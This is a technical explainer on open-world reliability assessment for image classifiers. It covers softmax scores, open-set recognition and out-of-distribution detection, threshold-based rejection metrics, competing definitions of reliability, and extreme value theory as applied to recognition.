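# Open-world reliability assessment for computer vision and its extension to control agents

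## Image classifiers and inputs from classes they were never taught

Open-world reliability assessment is the task of deciding, from a stream of unlabelled images, whether the share of unfamiliar images reaching a classifier has changed enough to matter. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) posed it as a separate problem in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*. They had in mind shopping sites and social networks, where users upload pictures and software sorts them into categories. Later work applied the same kind of statistics to control agents, programs that choose one action after another, such as the controller of a robot. The difficulty arises because an ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of categories and assigns one of them to every image, whatever the image shows.

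### From pixels to a predicted class

Take a network that has learned three categories, cat, dog and horse, from labelled photographs, and feed it a new photograph of a dog. Its layers reduce the pixels to a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, the embedding. A last linear layer computes one weighted sum of those numbers for each category, and these sums are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

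$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of category $c$, and $K$ is the number of categories in the training data. With logits of 2.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 0.5 for horse, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so the classifier predicts dog. Many systems also keep the largest probability, here 0.69, as the image's score, which should be high if the image belongs to one of the categories and low otherwise.

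If the network is shown a fox, it still divides the probability among its three categories, because the denominator has no term for foxes and "none of these" is not a possible output. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least one third. A fox sometimes produces an even spread, but low logits for all three categories don't guarantee one, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8.0, −7.0 and −9.5 are far lower than before for every category, but they give the same 0.69 for dog.

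Image classifiers can give high scores to inputs from classes they were never taught. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) traces reports of this problem to 1990 work on handwritten characters and reproduces it with a small network trained on the ten digits. The network gave most characters from the Devanagari script a high softmax score for some digit. Scores for unfamiliar photographs can be lower. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016), a large network classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish as "hammerhead", but with scores of only 0.15 and 0.25. Images constructed to fool the network into the same two answers scored 1.0 and 0.98.

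### New classes and new conditions

A known class is a category that the classifier learned to name. Every other category is an unknown class, and the number of unknown classes is unlimited. Dhamija and colleagues divide unknown classes into "known unknowns", for which developers have example images and can train the network to respond weakly, and "unknown unknowns", which appear only when the system is in use.

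Open-set recognition means naming images of known classes correctly while rejecting images of unknown ones. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) extended it to open-world recognition, a cycle in which the system collects the images it rejects, people label them, and the classifier learns the new classes without retraining from scratch. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) presents a classifier of the same name designed for this cycle, and adds that someone or something must also choose which rejected images are worth labelling.

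Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the binary task of deciding whether an image came from the same distribution as the training data. The detector does not have to name what the image shows. OOD detection also covers changes in distribution that introduce no new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a new class, which the paper calls semantic shift. A car at night is a familiar class under unfamiliar conditions, which is covariate shift. In covariate shift, the features that determine the category stay the same while others, such as the lighting, change. The system should label the bicycle "unknown" but still label the car at night "car".

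Open-set recognition and OOD detection share most of their methods. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on the standard tests of each and found that those that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the other. The tests differ more. Open-set tests hold back some classes of a single dataset. OOD tests usually take the unfamiliar images from another dataset, so new classes and new conditions arrive together and a good result does not show which of them the detector picked up. Jafarzadeh and colleagues use "OOD image" to mean only an image from an unknown class, so their problem excludes the car at night, even if darkness ruins the classifier's accuracy.

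### Rejecting by threshold

The simplest way to let a closed-set classifier reject unknown classes is to choose a threshold θ, accept the predicted class when its score is at least θ, and otherwise answer "unknown". *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) still uses this rule as its baseline, with the largest softmax probability as the score. The classifier rejects images of known classes if θ is too high and assigns unknown objects to known classes if it is too low.

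Suppose the cat-dog-horse network scores ten images, six from known classes and four from unknown ones:

| Image | Predicted class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | 0.98 |
| cat | cat | 0.95 |
| fox (unknown) | dog | 0.93 |
| horse | horse | 0.90 |
| dog | dog | 0.80 |
| cat | dog (wrong) | 0.70 |
| zebra (unknown) | horse | 0.65 |
| cat | cat | 0.55 |
| bus (unknown) | horse | 0.50 |
| kettle (unknown) | cat | 0.40 |

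The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known-class images that get the correct label and clear the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown-class images that clear the threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of known-class images that clear it, whether or not the label is correct.

| Threshold θ | CCR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 4/4 |
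| 0.52 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.75 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.94 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0/4 |

Raising θ from 0.30 to 0.52 rejects the bus and the kettle without losing any correct classifications. A threshold high enough to reject the zebra also rejects a correctly classified cat, and one high enough to reject the fox rejects a correctly classified horse and dog as well. The cat misclassified as a dog lowers the CCR at every threshold, because rejection cannot correct a confusion between two known classes.

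Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which plots CCR against FPR as θ varies. The system rejects nothing at the right-hand end of the curve, so CCR there equals ordinary accuracy. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends reading the low-FPR end, on a logarithmic axis, because most applications can tolerate very few false positives. If many unknown images have scores that round to 1.0, no threshold excludes them and the curve stops before it reaches low FPRs.

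Two other measures ignore the predicted names. AUROC is the area under the plot of TPR against FPR, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen known-class image outscores a randomly chosen unknown-class one. In the toy set that happens in 19 of the 24 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.79. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images. With six such images the threshold has to accept all of them, which lets in the fox and the zebra, so FPR95 is 50%. Both measures treat the misnamed cat as a success, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) objects to AUROC on that ground. The area under the OSCR curve does penalise it and comes to 16/24, or 0.67. (Usage is loose here. *SmoothOperator* (2026), for one, gives the name OSCR to the area instead of the curve.)

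*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports areas under curves, such as AUROC, but points out that they average over all thresholds, while a running system uses only one. Results from van den Bergh and colleagues show how much the average can hide. They trained networks on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on classes they had held back. When the unknown classes had little in common with the known ones, plain softmax reached an AUROC of 95.3%, but its CCR fell from 77.4% with nothing rejected to 53.4% at an FPR of 1%, where 99 of every 100 unknown images are rejected. On a harder split, with more similar classes, AUROC was 80.1% and the CCR fell from 74.0% with nothing rejected to 50.5% at an FPR of 10% and 21.8% at 1%.

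### High scores far from the data

A threshold can only help if scores fall as inputs become less like the training data, but a linear classifier's scores may rise. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between two groups of training points, as far from both as it can. In their example, dogs lie on one side and frogs and birds on the other. The classifier labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far it is from the boundary, including a raccoon that resembles none of the training images. Such classifiers commonly measure confidence by distance from the boundary, so an unknown object far from it gets a wrong label with very high confidence, as Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not catch such an object, because it removes only inputs near the boundary,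 between the two known classes.

Softmax on a linear layer behaves in much the same way. Doubling the length of the embedding without changing its direction doubles every logit, ignoring the constant that some networks add. The highest probability therefore gets closer to 1 as the embedding gets longer. The logits 2.0, 3.0 and 0.5 gave "dog" a probability of 0.69. Doubling them raises it to 0.88, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.98.

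Scheirer and colleagues call the danger open space risk: the risk of assigning a known label in regions where no training data supports it. For a single class, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_O$ be a ball large enough to hold all the class's training points and much empty space besides. The open space $O$ is the part of the ball that lies far from every training point; Bendale and Boult's 2015 paper makes "far" precise by cutting out a small ball of fixed radius around each point. The risk is then

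$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

or, in words, the fraction of the territory labelled "dog" that is nowhere near a known dog. On a line the arithmetic is easy. Suppose the dogs fill the stretch from 0 to 10 and $S_O$ runs from −1000 to 1000. A single boundary at 0 labels 1000 units as "dog", of which 990 are open space, a risk of 0.99. A second boundary at 12 cuts the territory to 12 units with 2 of them open, and the risk drops to 0.17. Scheirer and colleagues' own remedy worked like this, with a second plane parallel to the first.

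Bendale and Boult (2015) proved that a threshold can make open space risk as low as one likes if the score combines terms that shrink with distance from the training data. They also warned that at zero risk the classifier may recognise little beyond the training images. Open space risk also doesn't specify which space to measure distance in, and in 2016 they argued for using the network's late features rather than raw pixels. A bigger limitation is that open space risk doesn't account for where unknown images actually land. A new species of shark may land among the known sharks, where a limit on empty space won't catch it. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, embeddings of unknown classes had an average length of 32, against 95 for digits, so the unknowns were near the middle of the space rather than in its outer reaches. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs,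 though van den Bergh and colleagues describe a method based on the opposite finding for large datasets. The unbounded territory of linear classifiers is a real defect, but it probably accounts for only some of their errors on ordinary photographs.

### No labels in operation

Computing a CCR or an FPR requires someone to know what each image shows. In a laboratory someone does. In operation nobody does, and meanwhile the best threshold depends on how many unknown images are arriving. If a fraction $u$ of the inputs comes from unknown classes, the share of all inputs that the system handles correctly is

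$$(1-u)\cdot \mathrm{CCR} + u\cdot(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

In the toy set, the better threshold for the same classifier depends on $u$. When $u$ is 5%, the classifier handles 82% of inputs correctly with a threshold of 0.52, but only 67% with a threshold of 0.75. At 40%, the two thresholds do equally well. At 80%, the lower threshold gives 57% and the higher one 73%.

According to Jafarzadeh and colleagues, online businesses deal with this by paying people to monitor classification quality and adjust the system when it drops. This is expensive, and the monitors have to distinguish a real decline from the mistakes any network normally makes. It is not an option for robots or vehicles, which make decisions too fast for human oversight. The scores, however, are available for every image. Jafarzadeh and colleagues plotted them for six batches of 100 images, three normal and three containing 3%, 5%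 and 20% unknown-class images, and challenged readers to tell by eye which were which.

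## What it means for a classifier to become unreliable in an open world

Whether a batch with 5% unknown images makes a classifier unreliable depends on what "reliable" means. Jafarzadeh and colleagues start from the British Standards Institution's engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that an item will do its required job under stated conditions for a stated time. A classifier's job is to name images from known classes and, if it can reject, to turn the others away. The stated conditions include the mix of images it receives. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues point out in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* that an engineer setting up such a system can usually estimate roughly how many known and unknown images it will receive, and wants a threshold that suits that mix. If the real mix drifts from the estimate, the accuracy the engineer measured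 beforehand no longer applies.

### A change in the share of unknown classes

Let $D_1$ be the distribution of images in a reference period and $D_2$ the distribution of later images. Let $U$ be the set of classes absent from training, and $P_U(x; D)$ the probability that an image $x$ drawn from $D$ belongs to one of them. Jafarzadeh and colleagues then need a dissimilarity measure $\mathcal{M}$ and a tolerance $\delta$, which the user chooses. Reliability has changed when

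$$\mathcal{M}\big(P_U(x; D_2);\ P_U(x; D_1)\big) > \delta$$

The simplest choice of $\mathcal{M}$ is the difference between the two shares of unknown images. If the share was 1% in the reference period and the tolerance $\delta$ is two percentage points, a rise to 2% is acceptable and a rise to 5% is not. Other measures can give different values for the same difference. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, is 0.041 for a rise from 1% to 5% but only 0.003 for a rise from 41% to 45%. Jafarzadeh and colleagues leave both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\delta$ open because the consequences of errors differ between applications.

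The definition compares two periods but sets no standard for either. It treats the reference period as reliable no matter how many mistakes the classifier makes in it. In the paper's experiments, the network misclassified about one in five validation images from known classes, and its reference period still counted as reliable.

The formula is also silent about direction, so a fall in the share of unknown images counts as a change just as a rise does. (Read literally, the definition puts no unseen classes in $D_1$ at all, in which case the share could only rise. But the experiments begin with 1% unknown images, so there is some room to fall.)

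### Definitions that reward the wrong thing

Some earlier researchers used "reliability" to mean the classifier's confidence in a single prediction, or the gap between its confidence in one class and in another. Jafarzadeh and colleagues object that a classifier may put an image in the wrong class with high confidence, as the cat-dog-horse network did when it classified a fox with 0.93 confidence. They also note that any measure of reliability for a single input amounts to a classifier with a reject option, which open-set recognition already covers.

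Reliability in this sense is a property of a batch of images. One fox among a hundred images may be normal for a pet site. Even some training images score low, so a system that retrained itself whenever it met a low-scoring image would never stop retraining.

Zhang's 2013 paper on recognising vehicle types defined reliability as the rejection rate plus the accuracy. Under that definition, a system that rejects every image gets a perfect score, because its rejection rate is 1. Jafarzadeh and colleagues make the same objection to a 2020 definition based on the false positive rate, because a classifier that answers "negative" to everything also gets a perfect score.

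Robustness is the ability to keep classifying images of known classes correctly when the images are noisy or otherwise altered. It doesn't help when a network with no zebra class receives an image of a zebra. Accuracy is closer to what the operator of a shopping site cares about, but measuring it requires labels.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a set of images is out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold fixed by the user. Like Jafarzadeh and colleagues' definition, this one applies to a set of images rather than a single image, but it also depends on the classifier. The same stream can be out-of-distribution for one network and not for another, whereas the share of unknown images in it is the same for any two networks with the same list of classes.

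Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore need an argument that connects the share of unknown images with the quality of the classifier's work, and another that connects it with the scores, which are all that an automatic system can see. Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The classifier errs about equally often on every known class, so a change in the mix of known classes doesn't matter.
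2. Images from unknown classes bring additional errors.
3. The scores in a batch carry information about how many of its images come from unknown classes.
4. So a shift in the scores signals lost reliability.

### Easy and difficult known classes

Jafarzadeh and colleagues explicitly assume that equal errors are a property of a well-trained network. Later work by Rabinowitz and colleagues, which shares two authors with that paper, provides evidence against this assumption. They computed the correct classification rate (CCR) separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured inequality by dividing the standard deviation of these rates by their mean.

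With plain softmax scores from a large, recent network and thresholds that let through 10% of unknown images, the standard deviation of CCR between classes was 0.38 to 0.60 times the average CCR, depending on the collection of unknown images. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, an average CCR of 0.6 would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Some of this inequality comes from the network, and thresholding adds to it. As the softmax threshold rose, the CCR of the worst tenth of classes dropped much faster than that of the best tenth.

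With differences that large, a change in the mix of known classes can substantially lower the overall CCR. Suppose half the uploads to a site come from easy classes with a CCR of 0.90 and half from difficult classes with a CCR of 0.50, which gives an overall CCR of 0.70. If the difficult classes grow to 80% of uploads, the overall CCR drops to 0.58, even with no unknown images.

Under the definition, nothing has changed. An assessment rule, an algorithm that uses a batch of scores to judge the classifier "reliable" or "unreliable", might well raise an alarm anyway, because correct answers on difficult classes tend to have low scores, which is also why a rising threshold removes them first. The alarm would be false by the definition but useful to the site, which would need more training images of the difficult classes rather than a new category. Jafarzadeh and colleagues varied only the share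 of unknown images in their tests, so the results cannot show how often this happens.

### When unknown images lower accuracy

A classifier that cannot reject inputs gets every unknown image wrong, so its accuracy falls in proportion to their share of the input. With a reject option, accuracy also depends on the rejection threshold. Cruz and colleagues define open-set accuracy as the share of inputs handled correctly, $A = (1-u)\cdot\mathrm{CCR} + u\cdot(1-\mathrm{FPR})$, where $u$ is again the share of unknown images. For example, a classifier might have a CCR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.60 at a lax threshold, and a CCR of 0.66 and an FPR of 0.20 at a strict one.

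| Share of unknown images | Accuracy, lax threshold | Accuracy, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.760 | 0.660 |
| 5% | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| 20% | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 40% | 0.616 | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.544 | 0.744 |

The lax threshold is better until unknown images make up 20% of the input, and the strict one is better after that. Under the strict threshold, accuracy rises as more unknown images arrive. Rearranging the formula shows why:

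$$A = \mathrm{CCR} + u\cdot(1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{CCR})$$

Accuracy falls with $u$ only if the system classifies known images correctly more often than it rejects unknown ones. With the strict threshold, the system is right on 66% of known images and 80% of unknown ones, so replacing known images with unknown ones raises its accuracy on average, contrary to the claim that unknown images bring additional errors.

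When 40% of uploaded images belong to unknown classes, the classifier with the strict threshold correctly names only 40% of all uploads, down from 66% when every upload belongs to a known class. Jafarzadeh and colleagues count excessive rejection as a failure in itself because it also reduces users' satisfaction. Whether the classifier still does its "required job" depends on whether that job is to supply names or to avoid wrong ones.

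The extreme case is a new class that the system always rejects. Suppose this class grows to 20% of the input, and the CCR on everything else is 0.66. Accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.73, and nobody receives a wrong label because of the new class. The stream is no worse than before under Guérin and colleagues' criterion, but reliability has changed under Jafarzadeh and colleagues' definition. The second judgment is probably better for a system that can learn new classes, because a fifth of the input belongs to a category the system lacks, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues want assessment to help determine when to add categories.

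The table also gives some support for treating a fall in the share of unknown images as a change. Suppose an engineer picked the strict threshold for a stream with 40% unknown images, and the share then drops to 5%. Accuracy falls from 0.716 to 0.667, while the lax threshold would now give 0.742, so an alarm that prompted the engineer to choose a new threshold would be useful. If the lax threshold had been in place from the start, the same drop would have raised accuracy from 0.616 to 0.742, and nothing would need fixing. The definition treats the two cases alike, but one of Jafarzadeh and colleagues' own assessment rules reacts only to increases.

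Published accuracies don't show this dependence on the mix of known and unknown images. Van den Bergh and colleagues, for example, weight the two terms of the formula by the numbers of known and unknown images in their test set, so each figure holds for only one value of $u$. Cruz and colleagues say that how well a threshold works in use depends most on the proportion of known to unknown images and on how closely the unknown images used for tuning resemble those that arrive later.

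### How much the scores reveal

In Jafarzadeh and colleagues' data few known images had low softmax scores, but many unknown images had high ones. A batch is more forgiving than a single image because chance variation averages out. If known images have an average score of $\mu_K$ and unknown images an average of $\mu_U$, the expected average of a batch is

$$\mu_K - u\cdot(\mu_K - \mu_U)$$

Suppose known images score 0.3 higher on average than unknown ones, and individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The average of 100 scores then fluctuates by about 0.02 from batch to batch. A rise in unknown images from 1% to 5% lowers the average by 0.012, which is too small to distinguish from the fluctuation. A rise to 25% lowers it by 0.072, which is easy to detect. With 2,500 images per batch, the fluctuation shrinks to 0.004 and even the smaller rise becomes detectable, but each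 assessment takes 25 times as long. Better assessment rules use more than the average, but they still need the scores of known and unknown images to differ in some way.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier will represent unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones. A network can learn to tell trucks from cars without learning what sets a dog apart from both, and it may confidently label a dog "truck" if the features it relies on happen to match. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced embeddings for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats. A score based on distance from the training embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

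They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each collection of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both, which no detector in operation has. On the difficult collections, the classifier still could not separate the two groups cleanly, so the embeddings lacked the information needed to do so, at least in a form that a linear rule can use.

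Li and colleagues also object that softmax scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign. A blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog gets a low score even though both classes are known. A batch with many such photographs can therefore have scores just like those of a batch that contains unknown classes.

This is a strong argument against trusting the verdict on any one image, but a weaker one against judging batches. A score that separates known from unknown images only moderately well can still reveal a change in their proportions if the batch is large enough. Li and colleagues also accept that the usual detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. But how well a score separates known from unknown images depends on which unknown classes appear. When Li and colleagues selected the directions in the embedding that best exposed one collection of unfamiliar images,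 detection of other collections got worse. An operator who has tested an assessment rule on some unknown classes, such as zebras and kettles, therefore knows little about how it will respond to others, such as foxes.

Even a wide gap would not justify the final step of the argument, which infers from low scores that unknown images are the cause. Unknown images do lower the scores, but so do ambiguous photographs and difficult known classes, and bad weather may too.

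### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Cruz and colleagues mention one of their own systems, which had to recognise objects in snow and fog. As with the car at night, fog adds no new classes, so the system should still name the objects, and the share of images from unknown classes does not change.

Accuracy may not. Guérin and colleagues show what a change of brightness did to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

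| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Every image still belonged to one of the ten classes. By Jafarzadeh and colleagues' definition, the network was as reliable at 38% as at 94%. An assessment rule might raise an alarm if the scores dropped along with the accuracy, and the alarm would then be right about the harm and wrong about the cause, so that adding new classes would achieve nothing. At a factor of 2 the images already look odd, yet the network gets four out of five right, and a monitor that rejected all of them would mostly be throwing away good answers. (Researchers on control agents have a name for significant changes that leave performance within its normal range: nuisance novelty.)

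Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps both kinds of monitoring and adds a third, which checks the operating conditions that the designers specified. The test case is a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. If the specification requires clear air, then fog violates it, and a monitor could detect the violation from weather data without using the network's scores. This fits the engineering definition of reliability well, because visibility is a stated condition, just like the mix of classes.

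Many errors involve neither new classes nor new conditions. They persist in the strongest current models, which answer free-form questions about pictures and have no fixed list of classes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual perception than on text.

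The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. In that paper, "reliability" means this kind of consistency in a world that stays the same. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions about pictures, likewise found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

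Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial, so failures are more common than in a random sample. These figures are therefore not error rates for everyday photographs. Still, a coffee mug is a very familiar object, and a monitor for new classes would not be expected to flag it.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much such errors matter for image classifiers. They used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. In the 18 experiments with new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary test images. This share depends heavily on the mix of known and unknown images. For example, Jafarzadeh and colleagues' network classified 79.3% of known validation images correctly. If it never rejects anything,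 unknown images cause about 62% of its errors when they make up 25% of the input, but about 5% when they make up 1%, as in the reference period. In the 1% case, a perfect detector of unknown classes would miss the other 95% of errors.

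## Extreme value theory and its use in recognition

When the share of unknown images in a batch of 100 rises from 1% to 5%, the average score barely changes, but the few lowest scores can change considerably because few known images score that low. Extreme value theory (EVT) is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values of a sample. It can be used to judge how unusual a value is at or beyond the edge of the data. Vision researchers used EVT to reject unknown objects long before anyone applied it to the reliability of a whole stream.

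### Why extremes have their own limit laws

Random numbers can be drawn from a uniform distribution, which spreads values evenly between 0 and 1, or from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which larger values are steadily rarer but have no upper limit. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws from either distribution is nearly normally distributed. The theorem requires little more than a finite variance, because each draw contributes only a small part of the average and the shape of the original distribution therefore has little effect.

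The maximum is a single draw, so its distribution depends strongly on the shape of the upper tail. The largest of 100 values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is about 0.990 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 0.9999. For exponential draws with mean 1, the averages are about 5.2 and 9.8, and they grow without limit as the number of draws increases. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one draw is at most $x$, the largest of $n$ independent draws is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$. For any $x$ below the top of the range, this probability goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the maximum has a useful limiting distribution only after recentring and rescaling.

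The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem restricts what that limit can be. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from $F$. Suppose that there are constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$ for which $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ approaches a limiting distribution $G$, and that $G$ does not put all its probability on one value. Then $G$ is a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} > 0$$

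Here $\mu$ is the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma})$.

| Shape | Name of the limit | Upper tail of the source | Example of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi > 0$ | Fréchet | heavy, no upper limit | Pareto |
| $\xi = 0$ | Gumbel | lighter, usually no upper limit | exponential, normal |
| $\xi < 0$ | reversed Weibull | finite upper limit | uniform |

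The result holds only if the constants exist, and for some distributions they do not. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) point out in *Extreme Binary Classification* that convergence is generally harder to establish for maxima than for averages. The condition fails, for example, for a softmax score that rounds to 1.0 for a sizeable share of images, because the maximum of a large sample is 1.0 and does not converge to an extreme value distribution.

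The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the values above a high threshold $u$. Under the same conditions, as $u$ approaches the top of the range,

$$P(X-u \le y \mid X>u) \approx 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sigma+\xi(u-\mu)$$

for $y > 0$ and $1+\xi y/\tilde\sigma > 0$. This is the generalized Pareto distribution, with the same $\xi$ as before. It becomes an exponential distribution when $\xi = 0$.

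Vignotto and Engelke (2018) explain in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* that the two theorems require different data. Someone with 10,000 scores can split them into 100 blocks of 100 and fit a GEV distribution to the 100 block maxima, or take the 100 largest scores overall and fit a generalized Pareto distribution. The two sets of 100 usually differ, because some blocks contain several of the largest scores and others contain none.

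### Why the smallest distance follows a Weibull

Reversing the sign turns a minimum into a maximum. A distance $D$ is never below zero, so $-D$ never exceeds zero, and the limit with a finite upper end is the reversed Weibull. Reversing the sign again gives the ordinary Weibull distribution for the smallest distance:

$$F(d) = 1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right], \qquad d \ge \tau$$

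with location $\tau$, scale $\lambda$ and shape $\kappa$.

The Weibull shape parameter comes from the dimension of the space. If $n$ training points are scattered around a point $x_0$ in $p$ dimensions, with roughly constant density nearby, the probability that a given point lies within a small distance $d$ of $x_0$ is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius $d$, so it equals $c\,d^p$ for some constant $c$. The probability that all $n$ points lie farther away than $d$ is $(1-c\,d^p)^n$, which is close to $\exp(-nc\,d^p)$. The distance to the nearest point therefore approximately follows a Weibull distribution with location 0 and shape $p$. For real data, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be lower than the number of coordinates.

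A lower bound alone does not guarantee a Weibull limit for the minimum, although vision researchers often argue as if it did. The probability of falling within a distance $d$ of the bound must also shrink like a power of $d$. If the chance of a value below $d$ were $e^{-1/d}$ near zero, the minimum would have a Gumbel-type limit even though no value is negative. The bound may also not be zero, because the smallest possible distance is positive when $x_0$ lies well away from all the training data. Rudd and colleagues derive the Extreme Value Machine from Weibull minima with a lower limit of zero, which is one of the assumptions its critics attack.

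### From a fitted tail to a threshold

Suppose a Weibull with location 0, scale 2 and shape 4 describes how far images of dogs lie from the centre of the dog class, and a developer wants the distance that 99% of them stay within. Solving $F(t) = 0.99$ gives

$$t = 2\,(-\ln 0.01)^{1/4} \approx 2.93$$

If the developer fitted the curve to every distance, about 1% of dogs lie beyond 2.93. But if the fit used only the largest 100 of $n$ distances, the curve describes only dogs that are already in that tail, and the 99% is conditional on being there. The share of all dogs beyond the threshold is then

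$$P(D>t) \approx \frac{100}{n}\,\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ this is 0.1%, and with $n = 10{,}000$ it is 0.01%, one hundredth of the 1% that a reader might infer from "99%". To reject 1% of all dogs when $n$ is 1,000, the developer must set the threshold at the distance that 10% of the tail exceeds, which is $2(-\ln 0.1)^{1/4} \approx 2.46$. When $n$ is 10,000, the 100 largest distances are the top 1%, so the developer can use the smallest of them as the threshold without fitting a distribution. Vignotto and Engelke use the same conversion with the generalized Pareto distribution.

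### Predicting whether a match is right

Researchers first used extreme value theory in recognition to check whether the best match was correct. A fingerprint system compares a new print with every print on file and gives each comparison a similarity score. At most one of these scores comes from the right finger. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, reasoned that one score is not enough to model correct matches, but the many scores from wrong fingers are enough to model the upper end of their range. If the highest score comes from the right finger, it should be unusually high compared with the others.

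Their method keeps the $n$ highest scores, sets the top one aside and fits a Weibull to the rest. Including the top score would stretch the curve and make a correct match harder to detect. The method predicts a correct match if the fitted cumulative probability at the top score exceeds a level $\delta$. A level of $1-10^{-8}$ often worked well. With the Weibull from the dog example, this puts the cut-off at 4.14, so a top score of 4.2 would count as a match and one of 3.5 would not. A few dozen scores are too few to verify odds of one in 100 million, so $\delta$ is better treated as a setting to tune than as a real probability.

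For one face recognition algorithm, the method was wrong about 10% of the time at the setting where both kinds of error were equally common, compared with about 20% for a plain threshold on the top score.

Scheirer and colleagues thought that scores needed to do more than lie in a tail for the theorem to apply, since the top values of a sample still follow the sample's own distribution. They therefore imagined dividing the classes into groups, which they called portfolios, and taking the best score from each. The highest scores overall are then likely to be the best in their groups, which would make them block maxima.

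The limit theorem requires large blocks of scores. In the face and fingerprint tests with a tail of 75 scores, the tail made up 14.5% of the total. If each of the 75 were the best score in its own block, the blocks would average only about seven scores. In an image retrieval test, the tail was 25 scores, half of the total, so the blocks would average two. The method may still work, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to.

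The theorem also assumes independent draws from one distribution, whereas these scores all come from comparing the same image with different classes. Scheirer and colleagues relax this to exchangeability, meaning that the order of the scores carries no information, and assume that the scores for different pairs of classes have distributions of the same general form. But scores for related classes rise together. Bendale and Boult observed that a photograph of a hammerhead also raises the scores for great white sharks and whales, though not for baseballs. The top non-matching scores may therefore come from a few similar classes and provide less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

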